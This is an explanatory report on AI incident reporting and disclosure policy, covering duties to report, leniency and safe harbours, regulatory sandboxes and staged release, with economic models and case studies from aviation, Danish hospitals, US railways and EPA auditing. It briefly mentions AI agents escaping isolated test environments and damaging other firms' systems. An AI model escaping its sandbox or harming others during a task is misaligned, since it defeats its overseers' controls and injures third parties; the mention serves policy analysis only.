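# Learning from AI failures before a disaster: incident reporting, incentives to disclose, and staged deployment

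## Failures, near misses and the policies meant to bring them to light

Incident reporting means telling people outside the immediate workplace about a failure, so that others can learn from it or hold someone responsible. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done this for decades. Governments now want developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to do it too, while the harm from AI failures is still small. Their four main tools are laws that require firms to report, penalties and protections that change what a firm gains by disclosing, supervised trials of new products, and release in stages.

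A case from aviation provides a simple example of incident reporting. A flight crew descending into an unfamiliar airport found that their arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000. An aircraft a thousand feet too low on its approach can hit a hill. The crew confirmed the error, reprogrammed the flight computer and sent a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme that NASA runs for people who work in US aviation. The chart's publisher replied that it had missed the altitude during an update, had already issued a change notice and would correct the charts within two weeks. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) lists the case among the scheme's successes.

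### Incidents, near misses and root causes

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, it is an incident if a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and the patient takes it and falls ill, but a near miss if a pharmacist spots the mistake before the patient takes the drug.

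Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats near misses as one kind of incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that some include harm that might have happened, while others include only harm that did. Laws add narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act and "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. The choice of definition determines which events a firm must watch for and which it may ignore.

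Events that hurt nobody are worth studying because they are common and often carry information that accidents lack. *Patient Safety* (2004), an Institute of Medicine report on American health care, puts near misses at 7 to 100 times the number of harmful events, so a hospital department can collect enough of them to see a pattern. The Institute defines a near miss as an event that ends without harm because of chance, prevention or mitigation. Some near misses therefore reveal a danger that luck may not avert next time, while others show a defence worth copying, such as an alert pharmacist or a working safeguard. This argument assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes, which the Institute accepted nobody had firmly established for health care.

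Root-cause analysis is the investigation of the conditions that allowed an error to happen. In the chart case, where the error was a wrong number, investigators would ask how the publisher updates its charts, who checks them, and which other charts went through the same process. For an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, the conditions might include its training data, its tools and permissions, and the decision to deploy it at all.

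### The chain from noticing to fixing

For a small failure to prevent a large one, seven things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Someone records it before the evidence disappears.
3. Someone reports it to a person or body able to act.
4. Someone investigates the cause.
5. The lesson reaches others who run the same risk.
6. Someone fixes the cause.
7. Someone checks that the fix is in place and works.

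Other industries use similar chains. The Institute of Medicine sets out seven steps for handling near misses, from detecting them to evaluating the remedy. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) also describes seven stages, based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical plants, to help a site find which of its own stages are weak. The order matters because later stages can handle only the near misses that get through the earlier ones.

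*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the failures of a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician answered that this was not possible. The hospital had no printout of the treatment because the printing feature was off. When the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whether the machine could fail to spread its beam, the company's engineers said no. US rules then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and as far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received no report of the accident until 1986. Other hospitals with the machine did not know about the accident.

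AECL did investigate the next overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, seven weeks later. Its engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but they suspected a faulty switch, altered it, and told users the machine was now safer. In February 1986 the company wrote to a third hospital that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, that spring before anyone found a fault in the software. An investigation that settles on the wrong cause can be worse than none, because it falsely reassures everyone who relies on its findings.

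Sometimes a company learns from a failure but the lesson doesn't reach other companies. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too soon. The aircraft hit a mountain and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

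The DC-10 airliner shows how the chain from incident to repair can fail at the last step. In June 1972 a rear cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed safely, and investigators found that the door's latching mechanism could look closed when it was not. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says it had prepared a mandatory repair order but instead accepted a proposal from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to run its own repair campaign. In March 1974 the rear cargo door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 outside Paris, and everyone on board died. The aircraft's records showed that it had received all the modifications, but the recovered door lacked one of them, a support plate meant to stop staff from forcing the handle shut. Finding the error would have required inspecting the door itself. The FAA doubts that a mandatory order would have saved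 the aircraft, given that the records were wrong.

Checking can also reveal that a fix is too weak. In July 2015 the FDA warned doctors and pharmacists that they were confusing Brintellix, an antidepressant, with Brilinta, a blood thinner. It kept reading the reports and found five more cases, two of them with serious harm. The FDA (2016) then approved a new name for the antidepressant, Trintellix.

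### Four levers

A duty to report legally requires a firm to tell a public authority about certain failures, usually by a deadline. It acts on the reporting step but can also push firms to keep better logs. A badly drafted duty may instead lead firms to keep worse logs, because they can avoid having to report failures by not looking for them. For AI, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs. It also recommends an independent board to find the root causes of significant incidents, which would extend the policy to investigation and sharing. Wei and Heim observe that in other industries, mandates generally cover severe harm, while near misses tend to be reported voluntarily.

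Penalties and protections influence whether a firm or an employee decides to report a failure. A fine for concealment makes it riskier to stay silent. A safe harbour is a legal promise that a party who reports or tests in a stated way will face a reduced penalty or none. Confidential reporting protects individuals, since the receiver knows who reported but keeps the identity from regulators, employers and the public. These measures mostly affect reporting, but a safe harbour for testing also helps faults get noticed, because it protects people who look for them. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from failures from holding firms accountable for them, and note that the two goals conflict because people will hesitate to volunteer a report to an agency that may fine them for its contents. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal.

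In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product under supervision, for a limited time and with some rules relaxed. The aim is for problems to appear while the regulator is watching, so that they are reported sooner and the regulator can pass what it learns to other firms. Software engineers also use "sandbox" to mean a closed computing environment for training or testing a program, and the two meanings are often confused. "Isolated test environment" is a clearer name for the computing kind. It keeps a model away from the outside world, whereas a regulatory sandbox can let a product reach real customers when the ordinary rules would prevent it. News reports that an AI agent escaped from its sandbox refer to the computing kind.

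In staged deployment, a developer releases a model to successively larger or less restricted groups and decides at each stage whether to continue, change or stop. An AI developer might begin with its own staff, move on to selected testers, and only then open the model to the public. The developer should then notice failures while few people are exposed, and can repair the model before the next group receives it and check the repair during the next stage. These benefits depend on the developer making a real decision at each stage, which it isn't doing if it has a fixed launch date and no agreed grounds for stopping.

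### Why AI developers may stay silent

Under-reporting is the gap between the events that occur and those that are reported. Without outside intervention, an AI developer has several reasons to under-report, including the risk to its reputation. Customers and investors may take a disclosure as a sign that the product is unsafe, even if rival products have the same fault and their makers haven't disclosed it.

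The risk of lawsuits also discourages disclosure, because a frank account of what went wrong can help a plaintiff. Wei and Heim note that companies and individuals in other industries often cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. Some firms may go further and keep fewer records so that a court can obtain less, which would leave them with less to report even if a rule required it.

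Competition also discourages disclosure. A report detailed enough to be useful to other developers may also reveal how the model works, and AI companies have been reluctant to share such details. A known defect can also reduce sales. According to the FAA, at the time of the DC-10 accidents three manufacturers were competing for a market that many people thought too small for three, and a manufacturer needed its aircraft to fly without visible problems.

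If a criminal uses a model to defraud a stranger, or an agent damages another company's systems, the developer may bear little of the loss. Economists call this an externality. Disclosure also mostly benefits outsiders, because the public avoids a repeat and rivals learn of a flaw without paying to discover it. The firm that reports the failure bears most of the expense of doing so.

None of this makes silence certain. A company that expects the story to come out anyway may well prefer to tell it first.

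### Why regulators depend on developers

A regulator cannot easily fill the gap from outside. Sidhu and colleagues describe how an investigator explaining an AI incident needs to know how users interacted with the system, what actions an agent took, and whether anyone had changed its task or permissions. The investigator also needs the organisation's records of design changes, safeguards and approvals. The firms that develop and run AI systems hold most of this material, and usually the model as well. An outsider can question a public chatbot but has no access to a version used only by the company's staff.

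Investigators of the DC-10 had the door and could see that the plate was missing, despite the paperwork. An AI failure may leave no physical evidence, only a log on a company's computers, and if the company did not keep the log, there may be nothing to examine. Evidence about software was hard to get before modern AI, too. AECL claimed proprietary rights over the Therac-25's software design, so Leveson and Turner had to build a rough picture of it from documents about the accidents and repairs.

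Users, cloud providers and companies that build products on someone else's model may each see signs of trouble that the developer misses, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single party sees them all. Without a reporting channel, these signs reach government late or by accident. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Shaffer Shane urged the UK government to make sure it did not learn of novel harms from the news.

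### What each kind of evidence can show

Laws on AI incident reporting are new, so much of the evidence on whether these policies work has to come from economic theory and studies of other industries. Theory can identify the conditions under which a firm gains by looking for a failure and disclosing it. Given certain assumptions about the firm, it gives the direction of an effect but seldom the size. To estimate the size, researchers use natural experiments, which compare people or places affected by a rule change with others that were not. These estimates are specific to the industry studied and may not apply to AI. They can also be hard to interpret, because a rise in reports can mean that more failures occurred or that people reported a larger share of them.

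Reporting systems with decades of use show how reporting works in practice and which hazards it has helped to remove, but they provide much weaker evidence of how many lives it has saved. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Charles Billings, who helped to design the ASRS model, held that its value lay in close study of the narratives, as quoted by Hooey. Studies of learning can test whether people and organisations change their behaviour after a small failure or take their escape as proof that they are safe. Staged trials in medicine and other fields can show which faults each stage catches and which get through to the next.

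A single well-documented AI incident can prove that a type of failure happens and show how someone found it, but it can't show how often that type of failure happens. Comparing the text of a law with such cases shows whether the law would have required a report, but not whether the firm would have complied. Incident databases collect many cases and are useful for seeing the range of harms, but their totals rise with press attention as well as with failures, so a trend in the count may not reflect a change in how often failures happen.

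## Economic theory: when a firm will look for a failure and report it

Economists have modelled self-reporting since the early 1990s, mostly with pollution, unsafe products and corporate crime in mind. Their models assume that a firm works out what each course of action will cost on average and takes the cheapest, which real companies do less consistently.

### Reporting a failure the firm knows about

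The basic result comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). Suppose a firm that doesn't report a violation has a probability *p* of being caught, and pays a penalty *s* if it is. Silence then costs the firm *p* × *s* on average. If the regulator offers a reduced penalty *r* for reporting, the firm will report when *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. With a penalty of $10 million and a one-in-five chance of being caught, it will report at any reduced penalty up to $2 million.

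An 80% discount for confessing, which sets the fine at exactly $2 million, doesn't weaken the incentive to avoid the violation, because the firm expected to pay $2 million on average anyway. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating firms that have confessed, and firms that dislike risk benefit from replacing an uncertain fine with a known one.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest reasons why many violators still stay silent. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection. Some know that detection is unlikely in their own case. Others don't know they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may use a chemical without realising it is a regulated toxin. Ignorance is a particular problem with AI, because finding a flaw in a model can take deliberate and expensive testing.

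### Deciding whether to look

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to test a model for a dangerous flaw. The flaw exists with probability 0.3. The test costs $0.2 million and always finds the flaw if it is there. If the developer doesn't report the flaw, it comes to light with probability 0.2, and the developer then pays a $10 million penalty.

- Not looking costs 0.3 × 0.2 × $10 million = $0.6 million on average.
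- Looking, and reporting any flaw, costs $0.2 million plus 0.3 × the reduced penalty.

Looking for the flaw costs the developer less than not looking only if the reduced penalty is below about $1.33 million. A developer that already knew about the flaw would report it if the reduced penalty were below $2 million. Between those two figures, the developer would report a flaw it knew about but chooses not to look for one.

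| Reduced penalty | Average cost of looking and reporting | Reports a known flaw? | Looks for an unknown flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| $1.6 million | $0.68 million | Yes | No |
| $2.5 million | $0.95 million | No | No |

The gap between the two thresholds equals the cost of the search divided by the chance that the flaw exists, so it widens as flaws become rarer. If the chance were 10%, not looking would cost $0.2 million on average, the same as the search, and even a complete amnesty would give the developer no reason to search. Many of the flaws that could cause a disaster are probably rarer than that. For those, leniency has to be combined with other measures, such as a duty to test or public money for testing.

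The example ignores the cost of repair. If the regulator requires a developer that reports the flaw to fix it, and the fix costs $1 million, both thresholds fall by $1 million. The developer then reports a known flaw only if the reduced penalty is below $1 million, and looks for one only if the reduced penalty is below about $0.33 million. It may also be able to fix the flaw and tell nobody. If the fix removes any chance of exposure, looking and quietly repairing costs $0.5 million on average, which is cheaper than either not looking or reporting at any positive penalty. The public gets a safer model, but other developers with the same flaw don't learn about it.

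The example also assumes that the developer knows all the probabilities, cares only about average cost, can afford the penalty and loses nothing else by reporting. Finally, it assumes that searching doesn't change the chance that outsiders discover the flaw.

### When looking makes a firm easier to catch

That last assumption often fails. The Coors Brewing Company did a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. When it disclosed this, the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to explain why firms hesitate to inspect themselves.

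Suppose that the AI developer's search leaves emails and test results that raise the chance of exposure from 20% to 40%. Once it has found the flaw, staying silent costs it $4 million on average, so it will report at any reduced penalty up to $4 million. But not looking still costs only $0.6 million, so the developer will look only if the reduced penalty is below $1.33 million, as before. The records give firms that have searched more reason to report, but they give other firms no new reason to search.

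Ongoing monitoring creates a similar problem. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) began a line of work by economists and lawyers on what happens when a company must pay for every offence by its employees that the government detects. Monitoring reduces what the company pays by deterring some offences, but increases it by producing evidence of the offences that still occur.

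*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring reduces offences but increases the fines a company expects to pay. Without monitoring, employees commit five offences and the government detects each with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, they commit only three, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two offences, yet the company is better off without it. Raising the fine makes this worse, because monitoring still adds half a fine to what the company expects to pay. An AI company that logs and reviews what its agents do could face the same choice.

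Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining a firm more if it has not audited itself. Suppose a violation does $3 million of harm, and the regulator detects it with probability 0.3 if the firm has audited itself and 0.15 if it hasn't. A fine of $10 million for a firm that audited and $20 million for one that didn't makes the average penalty $3 million either way. The firm no longer gains by staying ignorant, and it still has a reason to repair the harm if doing so costs less than $3 million.

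The difficulty is that a regulator can seldom see how hard a firm looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes:

- **How the regulator found the violation.** If inspectors found it through the firm's own audit documents, the firm probably looked, and the fine should be lower.
- **Whether the firm disclosed it.** A firm can prove a violation to the regulator only if it has investigated.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed it.** The regulator adds a fine when it finds a harm that was cheap enough for the firm to have repaired, had it known.

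They call the last of these "inverse negligence". It penalises ignorance, whereas criminal enforcement usually treats a firm more harshly if it knew about the harm. For AI, it would mean an extra penalty when an incident resulted from a flaw that the developer would have thought worth fixing if it had tested for it. The regulator would need to know roughly what such fixes cost.

### How disclosure duties affect testing

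A law that makes firms disclose what they know about their products' risks can discourage them from investigating those risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. A firm that hasn't tested has nothing to advertise, and buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must publish a bad result and lose sales, and buyers correctly take silence to mean that the firm doesn't know the risk. Testing is therefore worth more to the firm when disclosure is voluntary.

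Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers more of the existing information, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to produce more information.

This argument against incident reporting is weaker than it first appears. In the model, voluntary disclosure helps because more good news reaches buyers, who then purchase safe products they would otherwise have avoided. The bad news, which an incident reporting system is meant to collect, stays hidden. On the other hand, the model has no repair stage, so it omits the possibility that a firm that tests in private will fix the problems it finds.

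The conflict would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because it could then require firms both to test and to disclose. But regulators know too little to specify every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. A fixed list of tests for AI models would probably have similar gaps, and would go out of date faster.

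Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Buyers in the model then expect full compensation and have no reason to care about the risk, so the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome. This conclusion depends on victims receiving full compensation, which a bankrupt company can't provide. It also covers only buyers, while an AI failure can injure people who never bought the product.

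### When silence reveals bad news

According to one argument, firms will disclose their products' risks even if no law requires it. Imagine ten firms whose products cause expected harm of $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5 per unit, with two firms at each level. Every firm knows its own figure and can prove it. If all ten are silent, buyers assume the average, $3, so the firms at $1 and $2 disclose their figures. The average among the silent firms is now $4, so the firms at $3 disclose too, and then those at $4. Only the firms at $5 stay silent, and buyers can infer their figure from their silence. Economists call this unravelling, and Polinsky and Shavell trace it to a 1981 model by Sanford Grossman.

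Suppose the market also includes ten firms that have never tested their products, whose expected harm also averages $3. Buyers can't distinguish them from tested firms that withhold their results. The tested firms at $1, $2 and $3 disclose. If those at $4 and $5 stay silent, the average harm among all silent firms is about $3.43. A firm at $4 would look worse if it disclosed, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. This hurts the untested firms, because buyers think their products are more dangerous than they are.

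Unravelling also requires buyers to notice when a firm discloses nothing, and firms to be able to prove what they disclose. Both conditions are doubtful for AI incidents. A customer who sees no report from a developer doesn't know whether there was anything to report, and a developer can't easily prove that nothing went wrong. Mandatory testing on a public schedule would help, because buyers would then know that a firm that reported nothing did have a test result.

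### The case against leniency

Leniency lowers the penalty for violations, which may lead to more of them. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* describes how environmental groups object that many US state protections for self-reporting let polluters go unpunished.

In the AI example without leniency, the developer doesn't look for flaws, and each flaw costs it $2 million on average. More careful training that reduced the chance of a flaw from 30% to 25% would therefore save it $100,000. If the regulator offers a reduced penalty of $1 million, the developer looks and reports, but the same care saves it only $50,000. If that care costs $75,000, it is no longer worth taking. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this loss by setting the reduced penalty equal to the average cost of silence, but a developer that must also pay for the search needs a bigger discount.

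*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) considers firms that profit from misconduct even after paying fines. In its numerical example, the authorities detect misconduct with probability 0.4 in each period. A firm can adopt a compliance programme that raises this probability to 0.6 and earns it a 40% discount on its fine. The programme cuts the expected duration of the misconduct by a third. But the discount makes misconduct more profitable, so the firm does nearly three times as much of it in each period, and expected harm rises from 7.118 to 8.656 units. If the government requires the programme without giving a discount, expected harm falls to 5.116 units.

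The numbers illustrate a possibility and are not estimates from real firms. Admati and colleagues also show that, in general, a discount can raise or lower total harm. Their result applies most naturally to deliberate choices, such as launching a model early to beat a rival, and less to a flaw that nobody at the company intended or knew about.

Leniency can also encourage misleading reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might confess to minor violations, hoping the regulator will stop looking for major ones. A firm that hasn't investigated might even invent a moderate problem to distract the regulator from a serious one it suspects.

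### Conditions that can limit the damage

A regulator can offer leniency only to firms that report promptly. Kaplow and Shavell's condition implies that the discount should shrink as the evidence grows. When the chance of exposure is 20%, the AI developer will report a known flaw only if the penalty for reporting is below $2 million. Once a journalist has the story and the chance is 80%, the developer would report at a penalty of up to $8 million, so a large discount would add little incentive. But if the deadline runs from when the firm "discovers" a failure, managers may put off the inquiry that would confirm it.

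Requiring repair prevents a firm from paying a small penalty and carrying on as before. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered to waive the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, a repair requirement also gives firms less reason to look for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico would give the lower fine to firms that investigate even if they don't fix everything, because some repairs cost more than the harm they prevent.

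Excluding reckless conduct from the reduced penalty keeps the full penalty for dangers that a firm knowingly accepted, where the deterrence objection is strongest. The exclusion needs to be narrow and predictable. Suppose the AI developer expects a reduced penalty of $0.5 million, but sees a 10% chance that the regulator will call it reckless and charge the full $10 million. Its average penalty rises to $1.45 million, and it chooses not to look. The EPA's broader exclusion covered violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. A similar rule for AI would deny protection to reports of the most dangerous failures.

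Mandatory monitoring removes a firm's choice not to look for failures. Arlen and Kraakman favour requiring firms to monitor and report, with a high penalty if they neglect these duties and a smaller penalty for the harm if they comply. Without the smaller penalty, a firm that monitored well would pay nothing for the damage it did and would expand a dangerous business too far. The duty also makes a firm's threat to report offences by its own staff more believable, since a firm that gains nothing by reporting has little reason to follow through. Courts must be able to judge whether the monitoring was adequate, but Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a poorly drafted duty will produce some monitoring, whereas liability alone may produce none.

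Another reply to the deterrence objection is to raise the penalty for unreported flaws. If the AI developer pays $2 million for a reported flaw and $15 million for an unreported one, looking for flaws and reporting them costs it $0.8 million on average, while not looking costs $0.9 million. The developer therefore looks, and the extra care in training again saves it $100,000.

To discourage misleading reports, the regulator should keep inspecting firms that have confessed to a minor violation. In the version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, the regulator inspects firms most often if they report nothing, less often if they report a minor violation, and never if they admit to the worst violation. It charges the maximum penalty for a false report.

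### Where the assumptions fit AI developers badly

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible penalty, which they interpret as the violator's wealth, is at least as large as the harm. This assumption could easily fail for small developers, and the harm from a catastrophe could exceed the assets of even the largest. If the developer in the example could pay only $5 million, it would report a known flaw only if the penalty for a reported flaw were below $1 million, and would look for flaws only if that penalty were below about $0.33 million. It would pay nothing for harm beyond its assets. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of US federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. This problem is a reason to favour duties that apply before any harm occurs, with penalties that a firm can pay.

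An AI developer that reports a failure risks lawsuits and lost customers as well as fines. If the first two would cost the developer in the example $1.5 million, it won't look for a failure even if the regulator waives the fine. Proposals for AI safe harbours therefore have to consider private lawsuits as well as official penalties. Where no law penalises a failure, a regulator's promise of leniency gives developers little reason to report it.

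AI testing is also less reliable than the search in these economic models. If a search found the flaw only half the time, the developer would still risk the full penalty for a flaw it missed, and would search only if the reduced penalty were below about $0.67 million. A developer cannot easily estimate the chance of a type of failure that nobody has seen before, and managers who think their AI is safe will underestimate it and search too little.

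Finally, Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm makes a different product with its own independent risk. AI developers use similar methods and often similar data, so a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's. In that case, much of the benefit of a search goes to people outside the company that does it. A discount just large enough to cover the company's own costs may therefore produce less searching than the public would want.

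## Studies of rule changes: immunity, confidentiality and publicity

Governments and other organisations have changed their rules to protect people who report, reduce penalties for firms that confess, or make failures public. Studies of these changes can test whether the incentives work and whether accidents become rarer. Several have no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of other changes at the time.

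### Immunity for pilots

In January 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised not to punish anyone involved in a near midair collision if one of them reported it. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), a circular for pilots and controllers, explains that many near collisions had gone unreported because the people involved feared enforcement action. The FAA also agreed to withhold a report from the public if the reporter asked in writing. It planned the immunity as a one-year study but extended it to the end of 1971.

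The circular has no yearly counts of reports, and neither do the entries from the FAA's official chronology that Don Brown quotes in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). The documents are evidence that the regulator thought fear was suppressing reports, but they don't show how many extra reports the immunity produced. With yearly counts, the immunity ought to make a good natural experiment, because it started and stopped on known dates.

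According to the chronology, the FAA ended the immunity because later reports had only confirmed what it learned in the first year. In May 1975 it began a broader programme that covered any unsafe condition in US airspace. The new programme gave no immunity for reckless flying, crimes, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or accidents. The pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential. NASA took on that role in 1976.

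The 1968 reports also help test the assumption that near misses and accidents have the same causes. Most of the near misses that the FAA judged hazardous happened in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board studied the 38 midair collisions of the same year and found that most happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. The causes may have differed, but the difference in location could also come from what gets reported, because pilots can't report a near miss if neither sees the other plane.

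An incomplete count of near collisions later misled the FAA about safety. After the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, when the government fired three-quarters of the controllers, the agency cited a falling number of reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before, but the number had in fact been rising. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how a consumer group obtained raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached its database. The FAA then raised its total from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

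Even a complete count would have been a poor measure of danger, because the FAA accepted whatever a pilot believed to be a near miss, however far apart the aircraft were. Reports rose again in 1985, but there were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

### Protection for Danish hospital staff

In January 2004 a Danish law began to require hospital staff to report adverse events. Under a clause quoted by The Health Foundation, a British charity, a report cannot lead to discipline by the employer, action by the health authority or criminal sanctions against the person who made it.

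A simple comparison of reports before and after 2004 would be misleading because some hospitals had already started reporting. *Adverse events management methods and results of a development project* describes a hospital group, H:S, whose staff filed 6,011 reports between 2002 and 2004. The law also introduced the duty to report and the protection at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them led staff to file reports.

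*Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that the law had made patients safer, despite the substantial resources spent on the reporting system. The finding is based on a literature review and interviews with key people. It is weak evidence that the law failed, since a review of this kind could easily miss a modest improvement.

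There is better evidence that most incidents still went unreported under the law. Hospitals filed 42,797 reports in 2016, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017), and the number had fallen since 2013. *Learning and feedback from the Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites an estimate that staff reported only 4% of incidents. It also lists reasons for not reporting, drawn from research on such systems, including being busy, being tired and finding the forms difficult, none of which legal protection addresses.

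Nobody learned anything from many of the reports that did arrive. Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national auditor, found that the agency in charge reviewed only a limited number of them because it had to go through them by hand. More reports would not have helped much until the agency had a better way to read them.

### Close calls on US railways

Railways provide more direct evidence on whether confidential reporting reduces accidents. In the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), a worker sends a report to an outside body, which removes the names and passes it to a team of union members, managers and government inspectors. The team looks for causes and recommends fixes. The railway agrees not to discipline workers for errors the scheme covers, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) agrees not to penalise the railway.

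This was hard to try in the railway industry because a 1908 law ties an injured worker's compensation to who was at fault, which gives workers and managers a financial reason to blame each other.

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed pilot schemes at four railways for five years each. The table gives the results for derailments.

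| Site | What the evaluators counted | Without C3RS, or with little use | With C3RS | Change | Comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | No significant change |
| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | None |
| 3 | All derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | None |
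| 4 | Derailments from human factors, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% (not significant) | −39% |

Sites 1 and 4 had the same percentage fall, but the evaluators credited C3RS only at Site 1, because derailments at Site 4 fell almost as much in areas without the scheme. Site 4 might have looked like another success without that comparison.

Site 1 has the strongest result of the four, but it began with more than twice the derailment rate of its comparison area, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal after bad years. Another safety programme was also running there at the time. At Site 2, the evaluators compared months in which workers reported at least one damaged switch with months in which they reported none, and the months without reports included almost four years before the scheme began. The evaluators also chose a different set of outcomes to analyse for each site, which makes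 a favourable result easier to find. The FRA, which runs C3RS, paid for the evaluation and used the findings to recruit more railways.

An effect is plausible because the evaluators could describe how it happened. A train that runs through a wrongly set switch damages the switch. At Site 2, crews used to try to repair it themselves without telling a manager, and if they did it badly, the next train derailed. Once they had protection from discipline, they told a manager, who had the switch fixed at once.

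At Site 1, incidents in a category made up mostly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month, while the cost of human-factors incidents fell by 53%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Anyone who judged Site 1 by its count of recorded incidents would have concluded that it was becoming much more dangerous.

At Site 4, by contrast, workers filed more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as those at any other site, with no visible effect on safety. The evaluators thought that some workers cared more about protection from discipline than about explaining what had gone wrong. Labour representatives at the site did not help carry out the fixes. The share of workers willing to file a report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83% at Sites 1 and 2.

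A later evaluation of the scheme as a whole is less encouraging. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time, and they could not rule out other causes. They also classified 232 of the fixes that railways made. About 44% were administrative, such as a new procedure, 27% were symbolic, such as a sign, and only about 16% were engineering changes, which don't rely on workers remembering instructions.

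GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022) found that only 23 of nearly 800 US railways took part in C3RS. Both freight railways in the original pilots withdrew. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a new pilot at one of the largest railways, but the evaluation was meant to improve how the pilot runs, not to measure accidents.

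### Leniency for polluters and the threat of inspection

The EPA's Audit Policy, which offers lower fines to firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations, is a closer match for AI regulation because it applies to companies. It can also be used to test the claim that leniency works only where inspection is a real threat.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) assembled data on what prompts disclosures under the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The enforcement result fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a firm accepts a discount only if silence is risky enough. But regulators don't choose their targets at random, and they may go after facilities with more violations, which would also have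 more to disclose.

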